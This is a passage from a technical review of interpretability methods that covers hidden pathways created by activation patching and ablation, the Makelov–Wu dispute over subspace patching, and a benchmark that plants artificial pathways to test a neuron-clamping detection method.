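| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit makes the network classify both B cases as A, but in the first case the score comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving that edited activation to the nearest point between the two A activations turns off neuron 3, and the score returns to zero. That point is the average of the two A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A, so mean ablation can also produce an unnatural state.

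An activated pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, whose score depends on neuron 3 and a number from the context. When that number is 0.5, the edited network outputs A, as intended. At 0.9 it outputs C, which no unedited activation in the example would produce. They therefore ask researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations outside the null space and to test it in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows this advice. Its intervention moved activations by 1.5 to 3.6% of their length at an early layer and by 5.3 to 14.3% at a late one.

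Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests by activating neurons that are silent without the intervention, the result still shows that the vector can cause refusal. It is not evidence that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already constructed a hidden pathway using linear algebra. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is always zero, so only the third passes information about the input to the output.

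Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third number, because the difference in the ignored number between the two runs activates the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). They used DAS to find directions that indicate which name comes first, then copied the values along those directions between prompts with the names in opposite orders. MLP 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name-mover heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in IOI. In the table, a fall above 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average.

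| Copied from the other prompt | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in MLP 8's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP 8's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-mover heads' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
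| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying one direction of the MLP seems to transfer almost half of the preference, but copying the whole MLP transfers none of it. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a part that the output matrix maps to zero. The residual-stream direction has neither problem. Makelov and colleagues could still find a direction in the MLP, with an even stronger effect, after giving the MLP random weights, so the existence of such a direction can't show that the MLP has learned anything about names. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

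Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that the model really uses may contain a large ignored part. Losing much of the effect when that part is removed then reflects geometry and does not show that the explanation is false. They also argue that an intervention that changes only 4.2% of answers does not identify any relevant structure. Their own search also found hardly any information about name order in the MLPs. For a second example, about recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer.

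Wu and colleagues illustrate the geometric point with the toy network's true direction, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full effect. But patching normally uses a vector of length 1, and this one is only 0.45 long. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect and raises the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the true direction do even worse on the test. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the illusory direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

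Both sides agree that the MLP direction isn't where GPT-2 small stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues are right that a direction shouldn't be rejected just because the model ignores a large part of it. But the random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues' main warning, that a successful patch along a fitted direction isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole component is a useful further check, though the whole component would look inactive if it carried two real signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it's unlikely to be common.

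### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on hidden pathways, so there is no way to score a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding their own pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

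Each planted unit measures how far the input to a later MLP extends along a direction $u$, and responds only above a threshold:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If the highest value is 3 and $b$ is 3.2, the unit outputs zero on every prompt, but an intervention that raises the value to 4.2 makes it output 1. Each configuration had 24 such units, in one of four designs:

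- Silent: new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included copying whole activations, adding average differences at various strengths, and several forms of DAS. An intervention counted as a success if it made the model give the source prompt's answer. To find out whether a success had used the wrong route, they switched off the planted units and checked whether the answer flipped back.

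### Distance doesn't reveal the route

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-route successes can be detected by how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. They measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and its distance from a flat surface fitted to its natural neighbours. They then used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well each measure picked out the wrong-route successes. On the pronoun task, both measures scored below chance in every model, between 0.21 and 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

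Scores below chance mean that the wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the decision after a small push, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. This may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways, so successes through naturally occurring pathways needn't be closer than genuine ones. But the result still shows that a small distance can't rule out a hidden pathway when an intervention succeeds. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions and used the same two measures to find cases where the planted units supplied most of the decision, the scores were between 0.53 and 0.84, so distance does carry some information about unusual activity.

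Some existing safeguards do not rule out this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared interventions at two neighbouring tokens in Gemma 3. The interventions changed the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one token strongly affected the model's stated confidence. This is good evidence that the effect did not come from general disruption, but the interventions at that token could still have worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

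The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each direction normally varies, is above 2. In Liu and Chen's tests, this kind of distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82. The threshold is also too low for long vectors unless the code rescales the distance. If an activation has 768 normally distributed numbers, natural examples typically have a distance of about 28, so without rescaling the library would flag nearly all of them.

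### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the edit. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each MLP neuron after the edited layer, record the range between its 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles at the last token.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and its margin, the logit difference in its favour.
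3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer: a value above the range becomes the upper limit, and a value below it becomes the lower limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives input from neurons that are already clamped.
4. Measure how much of the margin has gone, as a fraction of a typical natural margin:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{natural}}}$$

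Here $m_{\text{natural}}$ is the median margin on natural prompts. If $m_{\text{natural}}$ is 4 and clamping reduces the intervention's margin from 3 to −2, HPC is 5/4 = 1.25, and the model would have given the other answer without the out-of-range activity. If clamping reduces the margin only to 2.8, HPC is 0.05, and the answer hardly depends on out-of-range activity. A change in the null space gives an HPC of zero because it never reaches the later neurons.

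The table compares the test with the distance from the fitted surface. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Planted pathway | Distance at the edited site | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

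Clamping does well on the first three designs, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, because those designs push individual neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check. For silent units, whose natural range is only zero, clamping is nearly the same operation as the one used to determine whether a success counts as wrong-route.

In-range pathways are a much harder test, because every neuron driven by the planted units already has a permitted value. On the three larger models, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Liu and Chen then tried moving each layer's activations to a surface fitted to 30 natural neighbours before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. But on the pronoun task it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so no version of the test is reliable when the individual values are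 ordinary and only their combination is unnatural.

The test also misses hidden pathways that run through attention heads or act at earlier tokens. Later components may respond to the clamping itself, another form of self-repair, so the lost margin is an imperfect measure of dependence. The scores can also vary with hardware. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor reduced wrong-route successes from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853 and clamping's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

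### Searching for a direction can find the wrong pathway

Gradient descent often led DAS to the planted pathways rather than the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, when the pathway wasn't in-range, planted units supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100% of DAS successes. On the agreement task, the share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen. A planted pathway can also work on new prompts, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that DAS has found the mechanism the model normally uses.

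Grant and colleagues had tried to reduce the risk by training DAS to keep edited activations close to the average of natural ones with the intended properties. This brought them closer without lowering accuracy, but they warn that hidden pathways may remain. Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's pronoun task, again excluding in-range pathways, the penalty lowered the DAS success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that relied mostly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, most of its remaining successes used planted pathways even with the penalty.

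### What happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, adding IOI as a third task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They looked for successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models had an HPC above 1, and none did in Qwen.

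The exception came from restricted DAS, a more artificial search. It excludes the direction that ordinary DAS finds and the main directions in which activations vary, then looks for another direction that still changes the answer. On Qwen's agreement task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) had an HPC above 1 when the search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 (30%) did when it excluded four. Restricted DAS succeeded in only 6% of attempts on this task, so successes with an HPC above 1 made up about 2% of all attempts. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes across the three tasks had an HPC above 1 when the search excluded one main direction.

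All the suspicious cases in Qwen occurred at the last token and involved normally active neurons that had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the correct explanation in an unmodified model. At the same threshold, the test detected 80 to 94% of the interventions that succeeded by the wrong route through the first three planted designs, but at most 2.6% of those that did so through in-range pathways. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that standard interventions rarely push single neurons into a decisive role outside their range, but they reveal almost nothing about unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

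The low rates don't settle the earlier dispute either, because the disputed direction was among the neurons inside an MLP, a site that Liu and Chen didn't test. They edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had also found a direction that they consider genuine.

### What carries over to ablation

All these experiments count an intervention as successful if it produces a particular answer, while an ablation is usually judged by the damage it does. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing a circuit with patching it, and found that the effect sizes differed by 0.224 to 0.852 across five examples. The percentages from Qwen or the planted models therefore can't be used to estimate how often ablation results are misleading.

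The subspace problem does carry over to removing a direction, and the toy network proves it. Removing $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes

$$2 \times \left(-\frac{x}{2}\right) + x = 0$$

Removing $v$ destroys the output as completely as removing the third number, which carries the signal, so an ablation would wrongly suggest that the network normally relies on $v$. Zeroing the first or second number alone changes nothing, so testing the parts of a direction separately can expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 XL, where a closely related intervention, using a vector whose length needn't be 1, could replace one recalled fact with another. The intervention had almost no effect when they removed the part of the vector that the MLP's output matrix ignores.

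A random direction is a weak control for this problem because it is unlikely to combine an ignored direction with a dormant one in the way needed to activate a hidden pathway. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a fitted direction at all 80 layers of a model to test whether it was necessary for a behaviour the paper calls derailing. In one set of prompts, 18 responses stopped derailing and none started. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour. This rules out the explanation that removing any direction would stop the derailing, but removing the fitted direction may still have worked through a hidden pathway. The risk is probably lower in the residual stream than inside an MLP, since Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that every later component ignores.

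The closest evidence on zeroing comes from image models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Zeroing them after every layer lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with averages, matched random noise or registers from other images left accuracy within 0.1 points of the original. But these replacements hardly changed DINOv3's representations of the image, so they are a weak test. The DINOv2 result is more convincing because the replacements caused larger internal changes. DINOv2's accuracy was 67.3% originally, 48.4% after zeroing and 67.0 to 67.8% with the replacements.

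The damage from zeroing therefore can't come from losing information about the particular image. But the damage doesn't prove that zeroing activated a hidden pathway, because the model may depend on the registers' constant part. Zeroing also removed everything at those tokens, a much larger change than zeroing one head.

Zeroing a head can also disrupt a cancellation between components. Grant and colleagues describe an output $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$ in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel. When $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4) = (3, 3, 1, 1)$, the output is 1. Zeroing $h_1$ changes it to −2, which would reverse a decision based on the output's sign, even though the pair does not affect the output on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Zeroing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together would reveal the cancellation, because the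 output would stay at 1.

Nobody has yet tested the clamping method on ablations with known hidden pathways, because Liu and Chen's benchmark contains none. Adapting the method to ablations would also require deciding which natural runs should set the ranges, since an ablation often weakens the right answer without producing a definite alternative. If clamping reduces the damage from an ablation, out-of-range activity probably caused some of it. If clamping increases the damage, that activity was probably compensating for the lost component.

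Keeping ablations within the natural range may not always be possible. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations from one value to another along a surface fitted to natural activations. That works when some natural prompt has the desired value, but there may be no prompt on which a given head writes nothing. Similarly, Li and Janson point out that with optimal ablation, every replacement may give later layers some misleading information, so even the best constant can't always remove the problem.
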